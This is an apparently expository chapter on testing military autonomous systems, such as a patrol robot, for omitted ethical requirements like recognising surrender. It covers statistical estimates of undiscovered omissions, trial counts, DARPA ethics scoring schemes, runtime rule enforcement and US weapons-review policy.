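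Porter and colleagues propose an answer based on the training of doctors. A hospital lets new doctors do low-risk tasks under supervision, and a supervisor may ask what they would do about a harder case without letting them do it. As they show competence, they get riskier tasks and less supervision. Similarly, testers would certify and release a military system only for its least risky useful function. The riskier functions would already be in the software, running without any effect and recording the decisions they would have made, which Porter and colleagues call "shadow" decisions.

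One example is an autonomous aircraft that can gather information and attack. It enters service for reconnaissance only. While it flies real missions, it records when it would have used electronic attack against equipment. If experts find those decisions sound, the aircraft may begin to make such attacks, with a person approving each one.

The patrol robot could first be tried in a real town, where people behave more naturally than on any test range. It would send only pictures. Its software would store the flags it would otherwise have sent, and the panel would review them later. After a month, the panel might find hundreds of flags for police officers, a dozen for men carrying pipes and one for somebody who was trying to surrender.

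Shadow decisions are safe because nobody acts on them, but this also limits what testers can learn. If the robot had flagged a man for real, the soldiers might have shouted at him and he might have run. The recording shows only what he did when nobody reacted. It also doesn't show whether an operator could have coped with the flags, since the operator never saw them. On a real street, the panel may never find out whether the man with the long bag was a threat.

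The analogy with doctors has an important weakness. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that tests for people can be brief because people bring years of ordinary experience to them. A new doctor who gives sensible answers about twenty difficult patients will probably be sensible about the next one, but twenty sensible shadow decisions by a machine are weaker evidence about its next decision, because its errors may be nothing like human ones. The proposal also assumes that even the first function is safe enough, but a moving camera can still hit a child or enter a courtyard.

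### Estimating omissions from two reviewers

Testers will want to know how many omissions they haven't found. One way to estimate this is capture-recapture, a method from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers use the method for inspections in which several people separately read a document and list its defects.

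Suppose one reviewer finds 20 omissions and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 20. If that is also the share she found of all the omissions, her 15 are half of the total, which must be about 30:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the two reviewers have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 defects, so about five remain. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that the method needs only three counts: the defects only the first reviewer found, those only the second found, and those both found.

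Here those counts are 10, 5 and 10, and the number still missing is 10 × 5 / 10 = 5.

The estimate depends heavily on how many omissions both reviewers found. If they had shared only eight, the estimate would be 37.5, with about ten still to find. Somebody also has to decide whether two descriptions, such as "doesn't report the wounded" and "ignores people lying down", refer to the same omission. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates, so a figure from two is only a rough guide.

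The formula allows one reviewer to be better than the other, but it assumes that every omission is equally easy to find. Suppose there are really 40 omissions, of which 20 are easy and 20 are hard. Two reviewers work independently, and each finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each finds 20, with about 16.4 in common, so the estimate is

20 × 20 / 16.4 ≈ 24

The reviewers have found between 23 and 24, so they would conclude that almost nothing remains, when over 16 omissions do.

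Shared training has a similar effect. If neither reviewer knows about local customs, the omissions that involve customs appear on neither list and don't affect the estimate. A lawyer and a sergeant may produce the opposite error, because each finds things the other would never look for. If they have only two omissions in common, the formula gives 20 × 15 / 2 = 150. The people who together find the most omissions are therefore a poor choice for estimating how many are left. A programme with enough staff could use several lawyers and several sergeants and make a separate estimate for each profession.

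*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes four models for estimating the number of defects. One allows for some defects being easier to find than others, one for reviewers differing in ability, one for both and one for neither. The paper cites a research review that found the most effective estimators allowed for one of these differences. None of the models can count an omission that no reviewer could have noticed.

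### Estimating the chance of a new kind of omission

Repeated runs provide a different estimate. In *STADS* (2018), the software researcher Marcel Böhme compares testing to discovering species. The more often an ecologist still finds new species of beetle, the more she expects to find. The estimate uses a formula named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who said that Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War.

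Suppose testers run the robot 200 times and eight kinds of omission each appear in exactly one run. The chance that the next run shows a new kind is about

8 / 200 = 4%

This is because, if each run shows at most one kind, eight of the 200 runs, or 4%, each showed a kind that none of the other 199 did. The next run is in much the same position relative to the 200 before it, so it has about a 4% chance of showing a new kind.

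The 4% is the chance that the next run reveals a new kind of omission, not the share of omissions still undiscovered. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the minimum number of unseen kinds by also counting the kinds that appeared exactly twice. If there were four of those, at least about 8² / (2 × 4) = 8 kinds would remain unseen. Neither figure measures how serious the undiscovered omissions are. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that the next-run estimate is still useful when testers have seen no error, because an error would be something new, so the chance of seeing one next is at most the chance of seeing anything new.

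All of this holds only for the kind of run the testers have sampled. Böhme limits his claim to errors within the search space of the software that generates the tests. If all 200 runs took place in daylight with healthy role-players, the 4% applies only to other runs under those conditions, not to a night patrol or a street where somebody is lying in a doorway.

In a boundary search, testers deliberately look for problems, so the results don't represent an ordinary patrol. Testers who want an estimate should set aside a batch of runs drawn at random from the expected conditions and keep the software unchanged until the batch is finished. They also need people to judge every run in it. If the test software logs the man with the raised rifle as a pass and nobody watches the recording, his case isn't counted as an omission and the estimate is too low.

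## Writing a missing requirement so that it can be tested

Suppose the judges watch the recording and agree that the robot should have told the operator that the man with the raised rifle might be surrendering. The tester writes "the robot shall recognise surrender". This identifies the missing behaviour, but a contractor could claim to meet the requirement with a robot that recognises one actor surrendering at noon on an empty range. The tester has also assumed that the robot should be responsible for recognising surrender, which nobody has discussed.

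### Who carries the duty

A tester can propose giving the duty to the machine, giving it to the operator, or limiting where people may use the system so that the duty rarely arises.

The machine is a good choice when a person would be too slow, when the radio might fail, or when the job is to watch for hours while little happens. It is a poor choice if it can't sense what the duty depends on. According to a news report in Russian, Minval Politika's *Нейросети научились выбирать цели для убийства*, the American start-up Vals AI found that leading models often chose wounded and surrendering soldiers when picking targets from drone and satellite images. The account is second-hand, so it is weak evidence. Machines also repeat their mistakes. If one tired scout misses a white flag, the next may notice it, but if one robot misses it, every robot with the same software probably will too.

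An operator can understand a signal that nobody listed in advance and can be held responsible for the decision. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes an exercise at Fort Knox in which four ground vehicles moved and detected simulated enemies by themselves, but a person had to approve every engagement. This approval step protects someone who surrenders only if the operator sees the gesture before approving, so the machine must supply a recent picture in time. The protection still fails if the operator has too many flags to review or has stopped looking closely after a hundred correct ones. Uber's designers made the operator responsible for emergencies, but the car did not alert her when one occurred.

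A limit on use is usually the easiest requirement to write. A programme could keep the robot off crowded streets until someone has shown that it can operate there. Similarly, under the Department of Defense's task-based certification, officials can certify a system for some tasks and withhold certification for those the department considers insufficiently proven. But a limit relies on the domain assumption that the place stays as described. Stumborg and colleagues treat a mission's length and geographic extent as a separate category of risk, because either can invalidate an assessment made beforehand. For example, a robot cleared for an empty road at dawn may still be there when the market opens. It is especially hard to use a limit to keep a robot away from people who are surrendering, because surrender can happen wherever there is fighting.

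For surrender, the programme probably needs all three.

| Who carries it | What they must do | Where to write it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot | Report a possible surrender, with a picture | The specification |
| The operator | Check the picture and tell the soldiers before they see the man | Operating procedures and training |
| The commander | Keep the robot out of conditions in which nobody has tested it | The concept of operations |

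Each row depends on the others. In the earlier estimate, the robot's report takes two seconds, the operator's check takes ten and the radio call takes five, so the man has to stand there for 17 seconds before the soldiers know about him. A tester who checks only the specification would measure only the two seconds for the robot's report.

### The parts of a testable requirement

The robot's share of the duty might read as follows.

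> When a person in the camera's view and within 40 metres raises both hands, holds a weapon overhead or by the barrel, puts a weapon down, or shows a white cloth, the robot shall send the operator a "possible surrender" report with a picture and the time it was taken. The report shall replace any threat flag on that person and reach the operator's screen within two seconds of the end of the gesture. The robot shall do this in more than 99% of encounters, shown with 95% confidence, in daylight and at dusk, in dry weather and moderate rain, with up to 20 other people in the street. If the robot cannot tell whether the person has made one of these gestures, it shall report the person as "unclear", send the picture, and either keep the person in view or tell the operator that it cannot.

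It is long because leaving out any part would give the contractor a way to pass without solving the problem.

| Part | In this requirement | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The listed gestures, in view and within 40 metres | The contractor decides which signals count |
| Behaviour | A report with a picture, which replaces the flag | The robot detects the surrender but leaves the threat flag on the screen |
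| Measure | Time from the end of the gesture to the operator's screen, and the share of encounters missed | The contractor starts the clock when the software first notices the gesture |
| Threshold | Two seconds; fewer than 1%, with 95% confidence | The two sides argue about "promptly" and "reliably" |
| Environment | Light, rain and crowd | Every test takes place at noon on an empty range |
| Response to doubt | Report "unclear", send the picture and keep watching | The software has to guess |

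A robot could still meet this statement by reporting everyone as possibly surrendering, much as the permanently locked turnstile met the rule against free entry. The tester therefore needs a second limit, for example that the robot may give this report for no more than 5% of armed people who make no such gesture. The robot could also avoid failing by reporting "unclear", so the test plan can count that as a failure whenever the judges can plainly see the gesture in the robot's own picture.

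The list of gestures only approximates the legal rule, which protects anyone whom an attacker should recognise as surrendering. Somebody will eventually surrender in a way that isn't on the list. The system also needs separate requirements for people who are wounded and people who only pretend to surrender.

### How many staged surrenders are enough

Testers can never show that a robot fails in exactly 0% of encounters, but they can show that a high failure rate would be hard to reconcile with their results. Suppose the robot fails in 1% of encounters and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is

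0.99ⁿ

A robot that fails 1% of the time has just over a 5% chance of handling 298 staged surrenders without a failure, and just under a 5% chance of handling 299. A robot with a higher failure rate is even less likely to do so. If the robot under test handles all 299 correctly, the testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. That is not the same as a 95% chance that this robot's failure rate is below 1%.

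If the plan allows one failure, the relevant chance is that of seeing no failures or exactly one:

0.99ⁿ + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹

This doesn't fall below 5% until *n* reaches 473. Allowing two failures raises the number to 628.

The testers should choose one of these plans before they start. If they plan 299 trials, see a failure and then decide to continue to 473, a robot that fails 1% of the time has about a 7.6% chance of passing, because it gets a second opportunity. If the engineers change the software after the failure, the testers have to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

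The shortest plan can also reject robots that meet the requirement. A robot that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A contractor might reasonably prefer to pay for a longer test that allows a few failures.

All these numbers assume independent trials, and staged surrenders seldom are. Suppose 13 role-players each surrender 23 times, which makes 299. If the robot recognises a tall man in a light shirt once, it will probably recognise him the other 22 times. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this, which divides the number of trials by

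1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *m* is the number of trials per person and *r* measures how similar one person's results are. If *r* is 0.2, the divisor is 5.4, and the 299 trials are worth about 55 independent ones. With no failures, 55 trials support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 5.3%. If each person's results were always identical, there would in effect be 13 trials, and the limit would be about 21%. Recruiting more people and using more streets is therefore much more valuable than repeating the same scene.

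Another problem is that staged surrenders can differ from real ones. Role-players who have seen the list of gestures will face the camera and lift both arms high. A frightened person may raise one hand because the other is holding a child, or call out from behind a door. If one real surrender in ten takes a form that nobody staged, and the robot misses half of these, it fails in at least 5% of real surrenders even if it passes every trial. More trials with the same gestures would not reveal this. It would help to keep the list from the role-players and ask them only to give themselves up. The test report should also describe who took part and what they were told.

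### Where the threshold comes from

The 1% in the requirement is a round number, and somebody should be able to explain why it was chosen, because the limit determines how many trials are needed. A limit of 3% needs only 99 trials without a failure, whereas 0.1% needs 2,995.

One basis for the limit is human performance under the same conditions. The testers put scouts where the robot would be, stage the same surrenders and count how many the scouts miss. If scouts miss more at dusk, the limit for dusk can be looser. But human results are uncertain too. If scouts miss 3 surrenders in 100 independent trials, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The department also points out that experts have to interpret some human standards, which can make evaluations inconsistent. It adds that human measures may not suit a machine with new abilities. For example, a robot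 that can safely drive up to a man to look more closely should arguably do better than a scout who has to stay behind a wall.

Testers can also work back from the harm they want to avoid. Suppose patrols with robots meet 200 surrendering people a year, and soldiers shoot one in 20 of those whom the robot leaves flagged as a threat. A 1% failure rate would then lead to

200 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.1

deaths a year, or one every ten years. A 5% failure rate would lead to one every two years. An official can compare these figures with what happens on patrols without robots. The weakness is that "one in 20" is a guess, and the answer changes in proportion to it.

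The third basis is the risk that a commander accepts for a mission. Stumborg and colleagues intend commanders to use their list of questions as a checklist before an operation, so a commander could at least learn that nobody has tested the robot in fog. This basis makes sense for risks to the mission and, within limits, to the commander's own soldiers. It makes less sense for risks to the man with the raised rifle, because he hasn't accepted any risk and his legal protection doesn't depend on how much risk the commander accepts. The programme should therefore work with a lawyer to set the loosest permissible limit, and let commanders make it stricter.

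### Rules of engagement as settings

An operator can apply a mission's rules of engagement in the field only if the requirement specifies which settings the robot offers and which values they may take.

| Instruction for the mission | Setting | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the market | Where the robot may go | Any area that the operator draws within the patrol's route |
| Warn only about hostile acts | What triggers a threat flag | A visible weapon; a weapon in someone's hands; a weapon pointed at someone |
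| Accept more false alarms tonight | The score above which the robot sends a flag | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 |
| None, because the duty comes from law | Surrender reports | Always on |

No setting should let an operator switch off something the law requires. Stumborg and colleagues also want commanders to be able to adjust how autonomous a system is as conditions and their risk tolerance change.

Each permitted setting needs testing because it can affect duties that seem unrelated to it. Suppose an operator chooses "a weapon pointed at someone" as the trigger for a flag because it sounds the most cautious. A man who lifts his rifle above his head may sweep the barrel past the soldiers on the way up, so the robot would first flag him just as he begins to surrender. With either of the other two triggers, the robot would have flagged him earlier and the difficulty would be replacing that flag, so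 a test of one setting wouldn't reveal the problem with another.

Three triggers and four scores make 12 combinations, which would need 3,588 trials at 299 each, even without varying the area. Passing 12 tests at 95% confidence is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the robot had a 1% failure rate under every combination, and the tests were independent, at least one combination would have about a 46% chance of passing.

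Testers can save some of this effort by reusing recordings. The software applies the score threshold after the classifier produces its scores, so testers can use stored scores to calculate what the robot would have sent at 0.5 or 0.8. This doesn't work for settings that change where the robot drives, or for measuring whether an operator can cope with more flags. In those cases, the best remedy is to permit fewer values and make the software reject the rest. Testers should also change a setting in the middle of a run, since a flag sent under the old setting may stay on the screen after the change.

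### Readiness levels and the ASIMOV programme

A requirement about surrender covers one behaviour, but some researchers would like to measure ethical behaviour as a whole and give commanders a score. The largest effort is Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), a programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for benchmarks that measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. *Autonomous-systems ethics to be explored by DARPA program* (Daigle, 2024) lists the contractors, which include Kitware, Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales. The programme doesn't build autonomous systems. It has a group of advisers on ethics, law and effects on society.

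*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech and colleagues at Penn State and Lockheed Martin, proposes one such score. It would give a weapon a readiness level for each of the US defence department's five ethical principles. A 0 means that the proposed use is illegal. A 1 means that it meets the legal minimum, as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that minimum. Letters record ethical abilities beyond the law, such as A for "double intention", the principle that an attacker must deliberately try to reduce civilian harm and accept some sacrifice in doing so.

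They support the score with a graph. At the top is the claim that the weapon acts ethically, which they break into smaller claims until each can be checked against a simulation. In one example, a drone finds an enemy convoy in an area where it is allowed to attack, with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a lone taxi to the south. The score would combine the difficulty of the task, the evidence about the drone's design and what the drone does in many variations of the scene.

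Tying the score to a use rather than to a machine is sensible, for the reasons Wood gave, but the rest needs work. A lawyer can judge whether a use is lawful, but it's unclear what 20% better than lawful would mean. The letter A is more worrying, because Article 57 already requires attackers to take feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm, and the four legal principles that Arkin and colleagues list omit precautions. A team that followed their list might treat part of a legal duty as optional. Arkin and colleagues describe a method under development and report no test results.

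Results do exist for another scheme whose score has the same name. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a DARPA-funded project that involves Kitware, divides the five principles into 43 attributes and eventually into 135 things that a simulator can measure. Each measurement has a difficulty from 0 to 100 and a pass mark. In its vehicle example, the drone must detect a vehicle in half of the camera frames in which the vehicle appears.

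Diller and colleagues tested a simulated drone that searched for targets such as a mobile radar, in 215 configurations. It classified objects well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets close to civilian bystanders, even in configurations with a low difficulty rating. They conclude that nobody should use it where bystanders are likely. The drone's conditions for engaging a target covered confidence, several viewpoints and consistent labels, but included nothing about bystanders. This looks very much like a missing requirement, which the benchmark exposed because its designers had included a requirement about bystanders in their own list.

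Readers of these scores need to know how the arithmetic works. In each run, an attribute's score is the lowest difficulty among the measurements that the drone *passed*, apart from a small adjustment for partial credit. A separate figure gives the share it passed. Diller and colleagues provide this example:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement with difficulty 30 | Pass | Fail |
| Measurement with difficulty 50 | Pass | Pass |
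| Measurement with difficulty 80 | Pass | Pass |
| Score | 30 | 50 |
| Share passed | 100% | 67% |

The average readiness score is 40, with 83% passed. Failing the easiest measurement raised the score, which would have been only 30 if the drone had passed everything in both runs. Diller and colleagues intend people to read the two figures together, but a manager who looked only at the readiness score would reward the worse drone. They also call the share passed "confidence", which differs from the statistical confidence of the 299 trials because one successful run out of one gives 100%.

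The difficulty rating can mislead in a similar way. Each scene gets the lowest rating among its conditions, so thick fog and heavy rain at noon count as easy because the sun is high. This prevents a drone from earning too much credit for a pass, but it also means that "low difficulty" tells a tester only that at least one condition was easy. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme takes a lot of expert labour, and that simulation can't measure some things that matter, such as whether a physical stop switch works.

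*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026), from another DARPA-funded project at MIT and Saab, describes a method for finding the most informative tests. One statistical model learns how a scenario affects measured outcomes, and another uses pairwise comparisons to learn which outcomes a stakeholder cares about. The method then chooses which scenarios to simulate next. In a test with a firefighting drone, it searched for layouts of buildings and trees in which the drone's choices could cause a lot of chemical damage and the fire could spread easily. It found such cases more efficiently than alternative methods.

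GPT-4o made the comparisons in place of human judges, following written instructions about what to prefer, and the researchers checked the results against a formula they had written to match. The experiments are good evidence that the search works, but weaker evidence that it captures what real stakeholders want. For a tester looking for omissions, the more important limitation is that Parashar and colleagues need a complete list of outcomes in advance. If nobody lists harm to wounded people, nothing directs the method to search for it.

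### Weighting ethical attributes

A commander who compares plans in simulation may have dozens of measurements for each, such as civilian harm, risk to the troops and delay. Ranking thousands of plans automatically requires deciding how much weight to give each measurement. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, propose calculating the weights from the simulations themselves. A person approves the measurements beforehand and chooses from a few remaining plans at the end, but does not intervene in between. Akay and colleagues assume that an acceptable way to measure ethical attributes already exists.

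Their idea is that a measurement is informative if it varies more under some plans than under others. For each attribute, they take its variance under each plan and divide by the total, which gives shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. They then calculate

*E* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

and, in the simplest version, give each attribute a weight in proportion to its *E*.

This formula seems to do the opposite of what Akay and colleagues intend. They write that an attribute with similar variance under every plan should not get a high weight. Suppose civilian harm has a variance of 0.09 under one plan and 0.01 under another, so its shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and its *E* is about 0.47. Delay has a variance of 0.04 under both plans, so its shares are equal and its *E* is 1. Delay then gets 68% of the weight and civilian harm gets 32%. Another version compares the shares with the decision-maker's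 prior beliefs and gives more weight to attributes that depart from them, so an attribute that behaves exactly as the decision-maker expected would get no weight.

A corrected formula would still have an ethical problem. Akay and colleagues reason that casualties should count for less when they are high in every scenario, because they then help less in choosing between plans. That may be true of a choice between two attacks, but the law also requires the commander to consider whether to attack at all, and high casualties in every scenario are a strong reason not to.

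### Whether anyone can score proportionality

A military lawyer might object to all such scores. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the law leaves the comparison to a person who can be held to account for it. A score for proportionality would therefore replace that person's judgement with a calculation whose weights an engineer chose. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, supports using benchmarks to reveal a model's tendencies, but holds that they cannot settle questions of moral responsibility, lawful action or human dignity.

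Scores can also leave out the most important requirement, avoiding harm, so a system could get full marks and still injure people. *Ethics Testing* (2026), which concerns generative AI, criticises a framework that rates systems from 0 to 5 on transparency, accountability and fairness without carefully considering "do not harm".

Supporters reply that people would still make the decision. Arkin and colleagues want the score to inform those who decide whether to deploy a weapon. Akay and colleagues would leave the final choice to the commander, along with any principle that nobody can measure. These replies help only partly, because a tired commander may treat a high score as permission, and one who sees three plans out of ten thousand can't object to the weights that removed the others.

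Another possibility is to score the person. DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) describes West Point training software that gives cadets an ethical score for how they use autonomous weapons in a tactical exercise. This keeps the judgement with a human. The software's designers still had to decide what earns a good score, though cadets can dispute it in a classroom.

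British and American researchers are also studying whether people will delegate decisions to a machine whose decisions match their priorities. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's defence science laboratory, Dstl, describes trials in October 2025 on treating casualties when no choice is clearly correct, such as whether to treat an injured attacker before a victim. The researchers measured each participant's priorities, then showed the participant decisions by an AI that either matched those priorities or didn't. They asked whether the participant would delegate to this decision-maker, without revealing that it was an AI. This tests willingness to delegate, and a medic might be willing to delegate to a machine whose decisions reflect his prejudices.

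The objection holds for the comparison between harm and advantage, but it is much weaker for the facts that go into that comparison. Testers don't need a theory of proportionality to measure how accurately a drone counts the people near a target. In Arkin and colleagues' example, the drone could be required to report the hospital, estimate how many people are in the open, and notify the commander that it can't see inside the apartment building or the taxi. The commander would still have to decide whether destroying the convoy was worth the risk to the people nearby.

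### Enforcing rules while the system runs

A test can show that the robot usually reports surrenders. Engineers can also add software that steps in when the robot is about to break a rule. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, do this with SLEEC rules for a care robot that helps patients with diabetes follow a diet and exercise programme. A separate program monitors the robot, compares its situation with the rules and changes its behaviour if necessary. The team tested this program in simulation and on a real robot, and reports that it enforced the rules with negligible delay.

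Two features would be useful to the patrol robot. Each rule can have a scope, such as mealtimes or training sessions, so different rules can apply in different settings. A rule can also have a deadline with a fallback:

```
IF a flagged person may be surrendering
THEN send a surrender report WITHIN 2 seconds
OTHERWISE mark the flag "under review" and alert the operator
```

If the report is late because the software is still preparing the picture, the operator at least learns that the flag may be wrong. But the enforcer relies on the same sensors and classifiers as the robot. If nothing detects the raised rifle, the condition is never true and the rule has no effect.

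An enforcer also applies bad rules reliably. Under one of the care robot's rules, if a patient stops exercising after too few repetitions, the robot first encourages the patient to continue. If it has already done so, it asks how the patient feels. It suspends the session and alerts a nurse if the exercises have caused physical problems, but the team deliberately placed this check after the encouragement to avoid unnecessary interruptions. The robot could therefore encourage a patient who stopped because of pain to keep exercising. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the robot's software should deal with severe problems. A tester would want to know whether those parts exist and how they decide that a problem is severe.

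The department advises programmes to define clearly which responsibilities belong to the autonomous functions, the software that enforces limits and the software that handles faults. Suppose the patrol robot's radio fails while the robot is watching a man who has surrendered. The fault-handling software may instruct it to move where it won't block anyone, while the limit-enforcing software instructs it to keep the man in view. The requirement has to state which instruction takes priority, and testers have to cut the radio during a staged surrender to check that the robot follows it.

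De Sanctis and colleagues also let people add or remove rules without rebuilding the system. This suits rules of engagement, but a lawyer and an operator could write a new rule and put it into use on the robot the same day, before anyone has tested it in combination with the other rules.

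## Getting missing requirements adopted and keeping them current

The tester now has a measurable requirement about surrender, but the contractor is not obliged to meet it. The contract contains only the two-second rule, which the robot meets. Testers have no authority to add the new requirement to the contract, so they have to persuade someone who does.

### Four routes in the US system

| Route | Who decides | Can the tester block fielding? |
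|---|---|---|
| Report the gap as a limitation | The official who approves production or fielding | No |
| Ask for a new requirement | The office that sponsors the requirement, and the programme manager who has to pay for it | No |
| Raise it in the legal review | Government lawyers, who judge whether the weapon is lawful | No, though an adverse legal finding should stop the weapon |
| Have it weighed in the senior review of autonomous weapons | Three senior officials | No, though they can refuse approval |

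Reporting a limitation is the quickest way to press for a missing requirement. A sentence such as "performance against surrendering persons was not assessed" is easy to ignore, so the tester should write what happened, for example that the operator received an ordinary threat flag in all 40 staged surrenders. The responsible official can still accept the risk. For major weapons programmes, US law requires initial operational testing and a report to Congress before full production, but it doesn't require the test results to be good.

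Testers have more influence before the trial. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational test plans for major programmes and others that the office oversees. If a plan includes staged surrenders, the programme can't easily leave them out later. The office may not oversee a small scouting robot, in which case the robot's own service decides what to test.

To get a new requirement adopted, the tester has to convince the sponsor that it is worth the money. It helps to show that the requirement comes from law, since the sponsor may otherwise treat it as a cosmetic request. If the sponsor refuses, the tester should ask for the reason in writing and the name of the person accepting the risk.

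### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its defence department's own rules require legal reviews.

A missing feature rarely makes every use of a weapon unlawful, so the lawyer is more likely to approve the weapon with conditions, such as keeping it out of towns. Test results matter because a lawyer who reads only the specification cannot know that the software confuses surrender with attack.

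The patrol robot is unarmed, so it might never receive such a review. However, the U.S. Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) includes functions such as "cuing potential targets to operators" in its definition of semi-autonomous weapon systems. If engineers connected the robot's flags to a gun's aiming system, the combination could fall under the directive.

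CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would give lawyers more work, but it makes sense for software like the patrol robot's, since a soldier may fire because of what the software flags.

### The senior review under Directive 3000.09

A version of the robot that selected and attacked people by itself would need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding. Some weapons are exempt, including semi-autonomous ones and certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment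 such as missiles and drones.

The operational test director has a representative on the working group that supports these officials, but no vote. The test evidence must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, calls this a softer requirement than the older text's "ensure".

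A tester might present an omission in terms of the criteria that the officials must apply. Before development, they must verify that the design and the planned use account for "risks to non-targets". The criteria for fielding have no separate item on this, but they require testing in proportion to the consequences of an "unintended engagement", which includes force against people whom the commander did not intend to target. An attack on a surrendering man would almost certainly be an unintended engagement, so "The weapon may engage people who have surrendered" is a better heading for the tester's finding than "The specification is incomplete".

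The directive sets out an approval process. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in a briefing covered by Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and does not cover science and technology work.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since required the department to report each waiver to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, with the reason and the expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Congress can then object, but the weapon may already be in use.

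The directive also divides the work of writing testable requirements. The research under secretary oversees those for "all non-AI elements" and works with the chief AI officer on those that implement the department's ethical principles. An operational requirement for a learned component, such as not flagging the same man forty times, doesn't clearly belong to either task. The services can write such requirements themselves, but no central office seems to be responsible for checking whether they have.

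### How the US rules stand in December 2026

In June 2026, the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. No new text seems to be public as of early December, so testers can consult only the 2023 version. The department may have issued an update without publishing it. In April it approved new doctrine on choosing targets but did not announce it publicly, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story. A tester preparing for a senior review should ask the policy office which version applies.

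The department's Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, is the main guidance for operational testers of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It covers how to plan and carry out the tests, while other officials still decide whether to field a system.

In August 2025 the department began to abolish the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, its process for reviewing requirements across the services. It told the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the senior military panel at the top of that process, to stop validating the services' own requirements as far as the law allows and to concentrate on ranking joint problems. Testers now have fewer people to convince when they propose a new requirement, but there is also one fewer outside reviewer who might notice a requirement that the service has overlooked.

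The operational test office also lost staff in May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He called much of the work he was cutting redundant. The office kept its legal duties, so a smaller staff now has to read the test plans.

Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported in July that Hegseth had ordered a new portfolio manager for uncrewed systems. Hegseth's Project Agincourt began on 30 September and is meant to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Under the project, the manager coordinates requirements with the services and is trying out a buying method that emphasises rapid testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported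 new deadlines for the command in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support in Congress as uncertain.

A Senate bill would authorise a similar command with its own budget line and the authority to run operational tests. That would put operators and testers close together, which should help with missing operational requirements. It could also leave testers reporting to a commander who wants the system fielded.

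The best recent evidence on how programmes treat ethical requirements comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the GAO's October survey of ten officials, each working on a different AI project. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common the problem is, but these officials were describing their own work and had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

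The office that teaches programmes about the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, so testers who want help turning "equitable" into a pass mark may have trouble getting it.

### A mandatory performance parameter

Besides their list of questions, Stumborg and colleagues at the Center for Naval Analyses proposed making ethical safeguards a mandatory key performance parameter. These parameters are the few characteristics that a system must have to be worth buying. A programme manager who is short of money can trade away most other requirements, but failing to meet a key performance parameter prompts senior officials to reconsider the programme. Some parameters, including force protection and energy, were mandatory under the old joint process, so a sponsor had to address them or justify leaving them out.

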